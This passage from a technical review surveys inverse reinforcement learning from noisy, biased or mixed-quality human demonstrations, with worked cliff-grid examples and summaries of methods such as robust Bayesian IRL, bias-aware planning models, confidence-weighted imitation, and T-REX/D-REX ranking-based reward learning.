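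*Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, offers minor evidence on how much randomness IRL can tolerate. Perdikis ran maximum entropy IRL on a 5-by-5 grid with 200 synthetic demonstrations at a time. When each action had a 70% chance of being random, the inferred reward still led to the goal in 98 of 100 runs, and at 80% it did so in 83. When all the demonstrations shared the same distortions, some runs failed even at a distortion rate of 5%. The tolerance for random actions is less impressive than it sounds, because each demonstrator could take up to 25,000 steps among 25 cells, so practically every demonstration must have ended at the goal and revealed the reward's location. The inferred size of the reward was much less accurate. At 80% randomness, it differed by about 120% from the size inferred from clean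 demonstrations.

### Noise in the sensor

A faulty sensor tends to make the learner put the reward in the wrong place. Suppose everyone takes the long route, which has four cells just inland of the cliff edge, and a camera records each of those as an edge cell 10% of the time. The recordings then average 0.4 edge cells per demonstration. With the step cost held at 1, the learner infers an edge penalty of 1.55, the same as if one person in ten had walked along the cliff. Missing observations can instead raise the inferred penalty. If the demonstrators fit the model with a penalty of 2 and the camera misses half of the edge cells they cross, the learner infers a penalty of 2.18.

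Running IRL on only the most likely path behind each recording can turn random errors into systematic ones. If a blurred reading fits one cell with 60% probability and its neighbour with 40%, this method picks the first cell every time. Shahryari (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observation (Robust-IRL)*, also takes the less likely alternatives into account. The learner in that thesis can't see the expert and only hears it move, so it needs a model of how each state and action sounds. It starts with a guess at the reward and uses the guess and the sounds to weight the possible states and actions. It then averages over them, updates the reward by the maximum entropy method, and repeats the process.

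*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) tested the method on a hidden intruder trying to learn the habits of a patroller who guards a goal. The method did better than the most-likely-path rule as the noise increased. However, it makes the problem non-convex, so the learner can settle on a local maximum. The learner also uses its current reward estimate to interpret its observations, which could entrench an early mistake.

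### Rare gross errors

Some recordings are wildly erratic. They have a large effect on the inferred reward because the model assigns them almost no probability, and fitting them requires a large change in the reward.

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give every demonstrated action its own beta between 0 and 1, which they treat as the action's reliability. At a reliability of 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the reward, so the recorded action carries no information about the reward. The learner alternates between estimating each action's reliability from how well it fits the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on the doubtful actions.

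The prior makes this work. Zheng and colleagues write reliability as exp(−gamma²) and give gamma a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak reflects an expectation that most actions are fully reliable, and the tails allow for a few that are worthless. A Gaussian prior has thinner tails, so a learner that uses one still gives an erratic action more weight than it should.

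In the grid-world tests, 10% of the demonstrations had an average reliability of 0.1 and the rest averaged 0.9. The robust method beat both a Gaussian variant and ordinary Bayesian IRL at recovering the reward, ranking the actions and identifying the bad demonstrations. A second test used over 3,000 taxi trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen, with the training set deliberately chosen so that 10% of its trips were by empty taxis or contained obvious detours. On unseen trips with passengers, the robust method typically gave the drivers' choices a probability of about 96%, clearly higher than the other two methods did.

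"Noise" is also a poor description of some of the behaviour in the taxi test. A driver with an empty taxi is looking for a fare, not failing to reach a destination. Zheng and colleagues also group novices who misjudge the roads with cheats who take detours for money. Discounting both groups works while they are few. But the learner judges an action's reliability against the reward that the rest of the data supports, so if most drivers padded their fares, it would treat the honest trips as outliers.

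### Noise that lasts

So far each error has been independent of the one before. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a quadcopter pilot who tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still blowing a moment later. In the recording, the craft is on the left and turning further left, as though the pilot wanted to go there.

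A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the pilot steers back by half of any deviation, each gust disturbs two successive moves equally, and each move adds to the position:

recorded move = −0.5 × position + current gust + previous gust

The previous gust affects both the move and the craft's current position, so an ordinary least-squares fit of moves to positions gives −0.25 instead of −0.5. Recording more flights only makes the estimate of −0.25 more precise. A pilot who corrects this weakly appears not to care much about flying straight, and an IRL method that treated the recorded moves as the ones the pilot intended would presumably infer a reward that gives flying straight little weight.

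The remedy, which comes from econometrics, is to use an instrument, a quantity that influences the position but is unrelated to the shared gust. The position one step earlier can serve as the instrument because the gust had not yet begun when the craft was there. In the example, dividing the covariance of the move and the earlier position by the covariance of the current and earlier positions gives exactly −0.5.

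Swamy and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. The first, DoubIL, clones the recorded behaviour and runs the clone in a simulator from each earlier state to generate new current states. It then trains a policy to predict the recorded actions from those new states. The simulated gusts are different from the ones that affected the recorded actions, so the states and actions no longer share a cause. The second, ResiduIL, needs no simulator. It trains two networks against each other. One learns to predict the policy's errors from the earlier states, and the other, the policy itself, changes until those errors are no longer predictable.

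They tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, with noise that carried over from each step to the next. Both came closer to the expert than cloning did, and on the walking robots they nearly matched it given enough data. Longer-lasting noise makes the problem harder because the learner has to go further back to find a state the noise hasn't affected, and older states predict the present one less well. If the cloned and corrected policies differ widely on a large data set, the data probably contain persistent noise, and the noise most affects the states where the policies differ most.

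These algorithms recover a policy, not a reward, so IRL would need a further step. They also assume that the pilot ignores the wind. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this as a special case of a framework in which hidden factors may also influence the expert's decisions. If the pilot can feel a gust coming and leans into it, some of the unexplained movement is skill, and a learner that removes it as noise will fly worse.

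### Restoring noisy demonstrations

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair bad data instead of discounting it. They took expert-level runs by reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated tasks and corrupted each recorded state and each action independently with 20% probability (40% in one task).

Their method first looks for outliers. Neural networks compress the states and actions, and a standard test then flags any record whose neighbourhood is sparser than those of its neighbours. The method treats the less suspicious half of the states as clean, and does the same for the actions. It discards a state-action pair if both parts are suspect. If only one is, a diffusion model, trained to remove noise added to clean data, repairs it using the other. One diffusion model restores states from actions, and a second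 restores actions from states. Another network estimates how noisy each suspect record is, so that the method leaves nearly clean records unchanged and repairs the rest in proportion to their noise. Finally, the method applies behavioural cloning to the repaired data.

For a robot arm that has to pick up an object, restoration raised the success rate of cloning from 44% to 91%. An earlier method that gives doubtful records less weight reached only 53%, even with five policies combined. The other gains were smaller: from 68% to 80% for pushing an object, from 46% to 52% for turning a block in a robotic hand, and from a return of 4,457 to 5,066 for a walking robot. The last two gains are no larger than the spread between runs.

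Chen and colleagues then varied the noise in the picking task, always at 20% of states and actions:

| Type of noise | Success with cloning alone | Success after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Laplacian (heavier tails) | 54.0% | 87.4% |
| Uniform | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Gaussian with a fixed offset | 8.8% | 76.4% |
| Uniform with a fixed offset | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Gaussian and uniform mixed | 17.8% | 82.2% |
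| Two Gaussians with opposite offsets | 45.4% | 89.2% |

The method fails under uniform noise because the corrupted records are spread evenly, leaving no sparse regions for the outlier test to find. The good results for systematic error, in the rows with a fixed offset, come from tests where only a fifth of the readings had the offset. If a miscalibrated sensor shifted every reading by the same amount, none would stand out. Success also depends heavily on how much of the data the method treats as clean. It peaked at 91% when that share was half, fell to 54% at nine-tenths, and dropped to 3% at three-tenths, which left too little data to learn from.

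Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't change demonstrations that are suboptimal but uncorrupted, such as an accurate recording of an operator taking a needlessly long path. Restoration ought to help IRL where a sensor has recorded the demonstrator in the wrong place, since it moves the recorded states back towards the true ones. But Chen and colleagues didn't infer rewards, so their experiments don't test this.

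### When beta and the size of the reward cannot be separated

A standing objection to the Boltzmann-rational model is that beta and the reward enter it only as a product. Doubling beta and halving every reward leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. A demonstrator who wants something badly but is clumsy about getting it therefore looks just like one who wants it mildly and is careful.

Often this is harmless, because a robot that maximises the inferred reward will behave the same whatever the reward's scale. But it causes problems when something else fixes the units, for example if the step cost on the cliff grid is 1 because it stands for a known amount of battery charge. If a person takes the short route on 1.8% of trips, a beta of 1 with an edge penalty of 2 fits their behaviour, but so does a beta of 2 with a penalty of 1.5, or a beta of 0.5 with a penalty of 3. On the second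 grid, the safe route takes 13 steps and so is worth −13. A penalty of 1.5 makes the cliff route worth −12, so the robot walks along the edge. A penalty of 3 makes it worth −18, so the robot stays inland.

The same problem arises when a designer adds up rewards inferred from several people. If the learner assumes the same beta for everyone, a careful person appears to have stronger preferences than a clumsy one, so the careful person's preferences count for more in the total.

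With the step cost known, watching the same person on the second grid settles the matter. If they take the cliff route on 27% of trips there, the log-odds in favour of the safe route are 4 on the first grid and 1 on the second, which gives two equations:

beta × (4 × penalty − 4) = 4

beta × (4 × penalty − 7) = 1

Subtracting the second from the first gives 3 × beta = 3, so beta is 1 and the penalty is 2. If no part of the reward has known units, more grids can reveal the ratio of the edge penalty to the step cost but never the overall scale. The calculation also assumes beta is the same on both grids, so it will be wrong if the person concentrates harder on one of them.

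## The view that people err in predictable ways that must be modelled

When demonstrators' errors all point the same way, extra data only makes the learner surer of the wrong reward. Suppose that the demonstrators on the cliff grid wrongly believe that a fence runs along the edge, and take the short route on 90% of trips. With the step cost held at 1, the learner infers an edge penalty of

1 + ¼ × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.45

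although the true penalty is 2. After 100 trips, a 95% confidence interval for the penalty runs from about 0.29 to 0.61. After 10,000 trips, it runs from 0.43 to 0.47. The learner is now ten times more precise about a number that reflects an imaginary fence.

Many human errors tend to go in one direction, and psychologists have spent decades cataloguing them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats all errors as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Psychologists would favour the first explanation, because people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take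 (the planning fallacy).

If the demonstrators' bias is known, the learner can also correct for it when inferring the reward. Suppose the edge penalty of 2 comes from a 2% risk of falling at each edge cell and a penalty of 100 for a fall. The demonstrators trust the fence and put the risk at 0.45%, so they act as though the edge penalty were 0.45. A learner given their risk estimate can divide 0.45 by 0.0045 to recover the fall penalty of 100, then multiply by the real 2% risk to get the correct edge penalty of 2. A robot trained on that reward takes the long route, even though nine in ten of its demonstrations went along the cliff.

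### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put a range of biases into one mathematical form. They start from the Bellman update, which an ideal planner repeats until the value of every state settles:

V(s) = max over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + discount × V(s′))

The value of a state is the expected sum of the immediate reward r and the discounted value of the next state, assuming the person takes the best action. A person can make mistakes in any part of this formula.

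| Bias | Change to the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Lower the discount factor, or stop after a few rounds of the update | Distant rewards count for little or nothing |
| Optimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(omega × its value), then rescale | With omega at 1, an even chance of +1 or −1 looks like an 88% chance of +1 |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale | With n at 3, a move that works 80% of the time seems to work 98% of the time |
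| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r by log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size by −c × log(1 + r) | With c at 2, a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide reward plus future value by 1 + k × future value | A delay matters more when it is close than when it is far off |
| Neglect of duration | Replace the sum of rewards by something close to the largest one | The person pursues the best single moment |

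Boltzmann errors also fit the scheme, as a change to the "max". A learner that is given the change that applies can run the altered update for every candidate reward and compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations.

Chan and colleagues did this in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each carried one of four reward levels, which made 64 candidate rewards. They simulated a person with each bias at many strengths, recorded 3, 15 or 30 steps, and computed the exact Bayesian probability of every candidate. Exact calculation matters because an approximate method might have failed for reasons unrelated to the bias. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower is better.

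### When a biased person reveals more than a perfect one

When the learner had the correct model of the bias, it often did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfect one. This happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by an illusion of control with n at 0.1. At that value, the person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, so the bias is actually an illusion of having no control.

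A simulated driving task shows why. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping up speed. The learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner cannot infer the weight from the manoeuvre. If speed matters enough, a driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to pass the car in front, because that gains ground at once. Otherwise, this driver merges too.

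The log losses fit this account closely. Before watching any driver, a learner gives each of the four weights a 25% chance, for a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver lowered the loss only to 1.383. Watching the three-step driver lowered it to 0.690, very close to the loss of ln 2, or 0.693, for a learner that has narrowed four equally likely options to two. The five-step driver gave 0.824, as expected if only one of the four weights led to overtaking.

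An observer of perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best action. A perfect demonstrator on the cliff grid never takes the short route, which shows that the edge penalty is above 1 but not how far above. Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary Boltzmann errors can supply the missing information. A perfectly rational person always chooses a prize over nothing, whatever its size. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses nothing, but does so less often when the prize is larger. This part of the finding supports the noise view as much as the case for modelling bias.

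The result also depends on how strong the bias is. Chan and colleagues compared the perfect demonstrator with each bias at the strength that most helped inference, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. They suggest that one could train people to demonstrate myopically for a robot's benefit, but that would work only if the robot knew how myopic those people were.

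### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues then gave the same biased demonstrations to a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with beta set to 10. Its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior. The harm from using the wrong model far exceeded the differences between biases, and the driving task gave the same result.

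Evidence can leave a learner worse off than no evidence. On the cliff grid, suppose a learner assigns a 50% probability to each of two edge penalties, 2 and 0.5. The true penalty is 2, but the demonstrator believes in the fence and takes the short route. The learner's model gives that choice a probability of 1.8% if the penalty is 2 and 88% if it is 0.5. After a single trip, the probability the learner assigns to the true penalty falls from 50% to 2%, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 3.9.

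Myopia misleads the learner in the same way. In a small grid world, Chan and colleagues placed one reward near the demonstrator and another further away. A demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the distant reward and walks to the near one. The Boltzmann learner then infers that the distant reward can't be much larger, whatever its true size. Part of this error probably comes from setting beta as high as 10, which assumes few mistakes. A lower beta would have led to weaker conclusions.

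The learner could avoid most of this harm without an exact model. In many cases, its inferences were much better when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when it confused the two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. Because designers will never know a real person's exact omega, this may be the study's most useful result for them.

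Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, found a case where no reward they tried reproduced a biased driver's behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who defends the noise view by saying that the learner only needs a reward that reproduces the behaviour, even if it isn't the true one. Their simulated driver tends to overlook ice, which makes the car slip sideways on 40% of moves, but notices traffic cones. They let IRL fit a bonus for driving on ice, along with the amount of noise and the discount factor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show the problem, and a more flexible reward might have come closer. But a bonus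 for ice is an odd way to describe a driver who hasn't seen it, and a robot given that bonus would seek ice out.

Their own method assumes that the reward is known and infers what the driver overlooks. It recovered the biases of simulated drivers in real traffic scenes from about 12 minutes of driving each. In a simpler grid version, it was least accurate for the most dangerous bias, a tendency to ignore parked cars. In the model, even a biased driver notices what would be disastrous to miss, so the bias seldom affects the driving.

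### Inferring preferences together with beliefs and biases

Usually the learner knows neither the reward nor the bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred both at once. They concentrated on false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Under this rule, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. If both payments are 30 days later, the preference reverses, because the $100 counts as $3.23 and the $110 as $3.44. A person who discounts this way therefore plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

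Evans and colleagues distinguish two such people. Alice, who is naive about her future choices, takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Alice's walk is hard to explain by a simple preference for doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started.

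Their program describes a person by preferences, beliefs, degree of discounting, amount of noise, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. It tries combinations on a grid and weights each by how well it predicts the observed walk. In one test, someone eats doughnuts on two trips and takes a longer route to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

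The researchers had drawn the walks themselves, so there was no true preference to check this against, and they asked 50 people to judge instead. Of these, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to even odds, so they are weak evidence of what this person wants, though they suggest that counting choices is a poor guide to what someone values.

False beliefs can also explain a detour. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. When Evans and colleagues left open what the walker knew, both the program and the human judges rated false beliefs and plain preferences as more plausible than time inconsistency. The same detour can therefore be evidence of a taste for noodles or of a struggle with doughnuts, and the program should keep both possibilities.

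A designer can narrow the possibilities by watching people do tasks whose reward is already known. On the cliff grid, if the designer knows that the penalty for a fall is 100 and the demonstrators act as though the penalty for entering an edge cell is 0.45, the demonstrators must believe that the risk of falling is 0.45%. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this principle to people who misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls. Its method first learns what users think each action does and then infers their rewards on new tasks. The method needs either several known tasks or a limit on how strange the users' beliefs can be. With only one known task and no such limit, the learner could explain any action by supposing that the user expected it to lead straight to the target.

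In simulation, standard IRL failed to recover the rewards of misinformed users, but the same algorithm succeeded once it was given the learned estimates of their beliefs. When twelve people played a spacecraft-landing game, the learned beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did, and software that used those beliefs could help them land. The human study did not test whether the method recovers a real person's reward.

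Economists have used the same approach on professional tennis players. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is reasonable to assume that a server wants only to win the game, so where they serve reveals their beliefs about the chances of winning. In other settings, researchers commonly assume that people's beliefs match reality, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods which learn directly from recorded transitions make this assumption implicitly. Applied to the cliff grid, such a method assumes that everyone knows there is no fence.

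Other work relaxes parts of this assumption. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for several interacting agents, estimates each agent's expectations from behaviour and infers rewards in light of them. It leaves inferring beliefs and rewards jointly to future work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with demonstrators who neglect some features. The robot directs their attention to those features, collects new demonstrations, and assumes different levels of rationality for the two batches instead of pooling them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the idea that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. This matters particularly for false beliefs, which experience can correct. At a 2% risk per edge cell, someone who trusts the fence falls on about 8% of trips along the cliff, and will presumably soon stop trusting it.

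### Learning the bias from data

All these methods need someone to say in advance what kind of bias to look for. Shah and colleagues tried to do without that by training a neural network to imitate the way a demonstrator plans. Because behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a preference, they still needed further assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. For the rest, they tried two options:

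- The designer knows the reward on some tasks. The network learns from those how the demonstrator plans. The learner then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards on the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations.
- The designer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

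They tested both on random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator were an optimal one and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner earns when it uses the inferred reward. The third column of results is for the first option, with known rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks.

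| Demonstrator | Network that assumes optimality | Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | Network that learns the bias | Exact planner that assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
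| Naive hyperbolic discounter with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

On average, networks that learned the demonstrator's bias scored higher than networks that assumed one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. For an optimal demonstrator, that replacement lowered the score from 98.1% to 86.9%. They recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about bias.

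Their table supports that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. In those cases, the exact planner did very well even when it assumed the wrong bias, probably because a biased person who reaches the best square still shows where it is. When the demonstrators were also noisy, the exact planner's score often collapsed, and the learned model did far better. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner that allows for noise.

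The second option did nearly as well as the first, averaging 86.4%, but it depended entirely on the assumption that demonstrators are near-optimal. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on perfect planners, the average fell to 2.6%.

### Real people and mixed biases

Most of the evidence comes from simulated demonstrators because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an experimenter can't assign a real person a bias and has no independent record of that person's reward to check the inferred reward against.

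Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, did use data from real people, 52 of whom crossed a simulated road and 47 of whom overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians). Beyond those steps, each planner uses a learned estimate of what will follow. Another network weights the planners according to the situation, so the model can represent a pedestrian who looks less far ahead when a car is near.

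On trips held back from training, this method correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard IRL method. A single planner with a fixed, limited horizon reached 61.0% and 65.4%, so letting foresight vary with the situation improved accuracy. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, was more accurate than all three, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

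Modelling people's limited foresight improved the predictions but changed the inferred reward much less. The rewards from the new method and the standard one had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two runs of the new method agreed only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. These results support modelling bias less strongly than the simulations do, though this may be because of the tasks, where a bad decision usually has consequences within seconds. Nobody knows which method's reward is closer to what the participants wanted.

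The participants may also have misjudged the cars' speed or feared a collision more than the score warranted, and the method models neither. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people show a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, but each of their simulated people has only one. Their encouraging result about approximate models may not carry over to mixtures, because biases can cancel each other out.

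Suppose a demonstrator on the cliff grid believes the risk of falling is 1% per edge cell when it is really 2%, but also fears a fall twice as much as they should. The two errors cancel out, so a learner that models neither infers the correct penalty of 2 per edge cell. A learner that corrects only for the false belief divides 2 by 1% to get a penalty of 200 for a fall, then multiplies by the true 2% risk to get a penalty of 4 per edge cell. Its robot will take up to 16 extra steps to avoid four edge cells, when avoiding them justifies only 8.

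## The view that the data mix good and bad demonstrators, whose quality can be estimated

Correcting for a demonstrator's bias requires knowing what the bias is. A designer with recordings from hundreds of people seldom knows any one person's bias, but may have a fair idea of who is good at the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing company that can record professionals, test drivers and trainees. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) points out that household robots learn from carers and relatives, who differ in habits as well as skill.

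If quality varies this much, good behaviour is often already in the data and the learner only has to give it more weight. Judging demonstrations is also easier than giving them, so someone who can't steer a robot arm smoothly can usually still tell which of two attempts went better. The bad demonstrations may even provide information that a data set of identical experts would not, because the task probably rewards whatever the better attempts have and the worse ones lack.

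### What pooling does to the inferred reward

Suppose two people use the cliff grid and both want the same thing, with an edge penalty of 2. The careful one has a beta of 1 and takes the short route on 1.8% of trips. The careless one has a beta of 0.25 and takes it on 26.9%. If each supplies half the recordings, the short route makes up 14.3% of the data. A learner that treats them as one person with a beta of 1 infers a penalty of

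1 + ¼ × ln(0.857 / 0.143) ≈ 1.45

On the second grid, where the safe route takes 13 steps, a robot stays away from the edge only if the penalty is above 1.75. This robot walks along the edge, although neither person thinks the edge is that harmless.

A learner with the correct beta for each person would avoid this mistake. The log-odds in favour of the long route are 4 for the careful person and 1 for the careless one. Dividing each by the person's beta gives 4 both times, which corresponds to a penalty of 2. The careless person's recordings are therefore usable if the learner has the correct beta for that person.

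A policy that matches the pooled feature counts also earns only the demonstrators' average return, which here is −10.57, worse than the −10 from always taking the long route.

### Confidence labels

One remedy is to have someone score the data. In the scheme of Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, a score, called a confidence, is the probability that a recorded move came from an optimal policy and not from a worse one. If delta is the fraction of bad moves, the learner can recover averages over the good moves alone by giving each move the weight

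weight = confidence / (1 − delta)

When delta is 0.5, a move with a confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 1.8, and one with a confidence of 0.1 has a weight of 0.2.

Scoring every move would be tedious, so Wu and colleagues devised two methods that need scores for only part of the data. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to distinguish the learner's moves from the demonstrators' and rewards the learner for moves the network classifies as the demonstrators'. The first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored moves, treating each as partly a good example and partly a bad one in proportion to its confidence score. The classifier then scores the remaining moves, and the learner imitates all the moves, weighted by their scores.

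The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores because errors in them carry over into the imitation. It mixes the learner's moves with bad moves, in the same proportions as good and bad moves in the data, and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the whole data set. Since the bad moves are the same in both, the learner's moves have to match the good ones.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots. A third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones, and a simulated labeller scored a random 20% of the moves. Both clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL on the same data, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm.

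That test covers careless labellers, but a labeller with a mistaken belief is more dangerous. Suppose we apply the weights to whole routes in maximum entropy IRL, and a tenth of the demonstrations on the first grid take the short route, which gives an unweighted penalty of 1.55. A sensible labeller who gives the short route a confidence of 0.2 and the long route a confidence of 1 raises the inferred penalty to 1.95. A labeller who believes in the imaginary fence might give the short route 1 and the long route 0.5. This lowers the penalty to 1.38, so the learner would have done better without any labels.

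### Rankings that point beyond the best demonstration

Many people would find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to put a probability on either. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such rankings. It assumes that

P(B ranks above A) = exp(return of B) / (exp(return of A) + exp(return of B))

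and adjusts the reward until the given rankings are as probable as possible. The learner doesn't need to see the demonstrators' actions or compute a policy while it learns the reward, because this is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of recordings.

Unlike ordinary IRL, which infers a reward that justifies the demonstrations, T-REX infers one that explains why some are better than others. The difference matters when nobody demonstrates the best behaviour. Suppose the first grid also has a middle route with 8 steps and 2 edge cells. Half of the demonstrations take the short route, half take the middle one, and none takes the long one. With the step cost fixed at 1, maximum entropy IRL infers an edge penalty of 0.58, which makes the short route best.

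Now someone ranks the middle route above the short one. That ranking requires

8 + 2 × penalty < 6 + 4 × penalty

so the penalty must be above 1. Any penalty above 1 makes the long route better than both of the others, and the learner will choose it without ever having seen it. If people prefer the middle route in 88% of comparisons, the penalty that fits best is about 2, the true value.

T-REX still needs a ranking. Later the same year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, found a way to produce one without human help. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

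1. Clone the demonstrators' behaviour.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. On Atari games the share of random actions was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, then train a new policy on it.

A feature that becomes rarer as noise increases is probably something the demonstrators were trying to achieve, while one that appears equally often at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

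The table gives the average scores of the trained policies on Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and each figure for T-REX and D-REX is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
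| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These results changed expectations, since earlier imitation methods had usually done no better than their demonstrators. But they are weaker evidence that the inferred rewards were right. The policies got their very high Q*bert scores from tricks they could repeat for points, and T-REX's reward for that game predicted the true score poorly. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

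Brown, Goo and Niekum also worked out a condition under which the learner is sure to beat its demonstrators. With reward weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the demonstrators must fall short of the best possible return by more than

largest gap in feature counts + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − discount)

where the gap is between the learned policy and an optimal one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of just 0.01 in the reward of a single state adds 2 to the required shortfall. It is therefore easier to guarantee an improvement on bad demonstrators than on good ones.

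Rankings also make the reward less ambiguous, because each comparison rules out part of the space of possible reward weights. If comparisons cut this space at random, seven would be enough to remove 99% of it. Real comparisons aren't random in this way, and Brown, Goo and Niekum offer their noisy runs as a practical substitute for random cuts.

### When the rankings are wrong

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the ranked pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of Atari games. The workers' majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games. It also worked on simulated robots when the runs were ranked only by the order in which a learning program had produced them, with later runs assumed to be better.

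These errors mostly had no common direction. But if the rankers all believe the fence exists, they rank the short route above the middle one, and the fitted penalty falls below 1. T-REX then extrapolates in the wrong direction with the same confidence.

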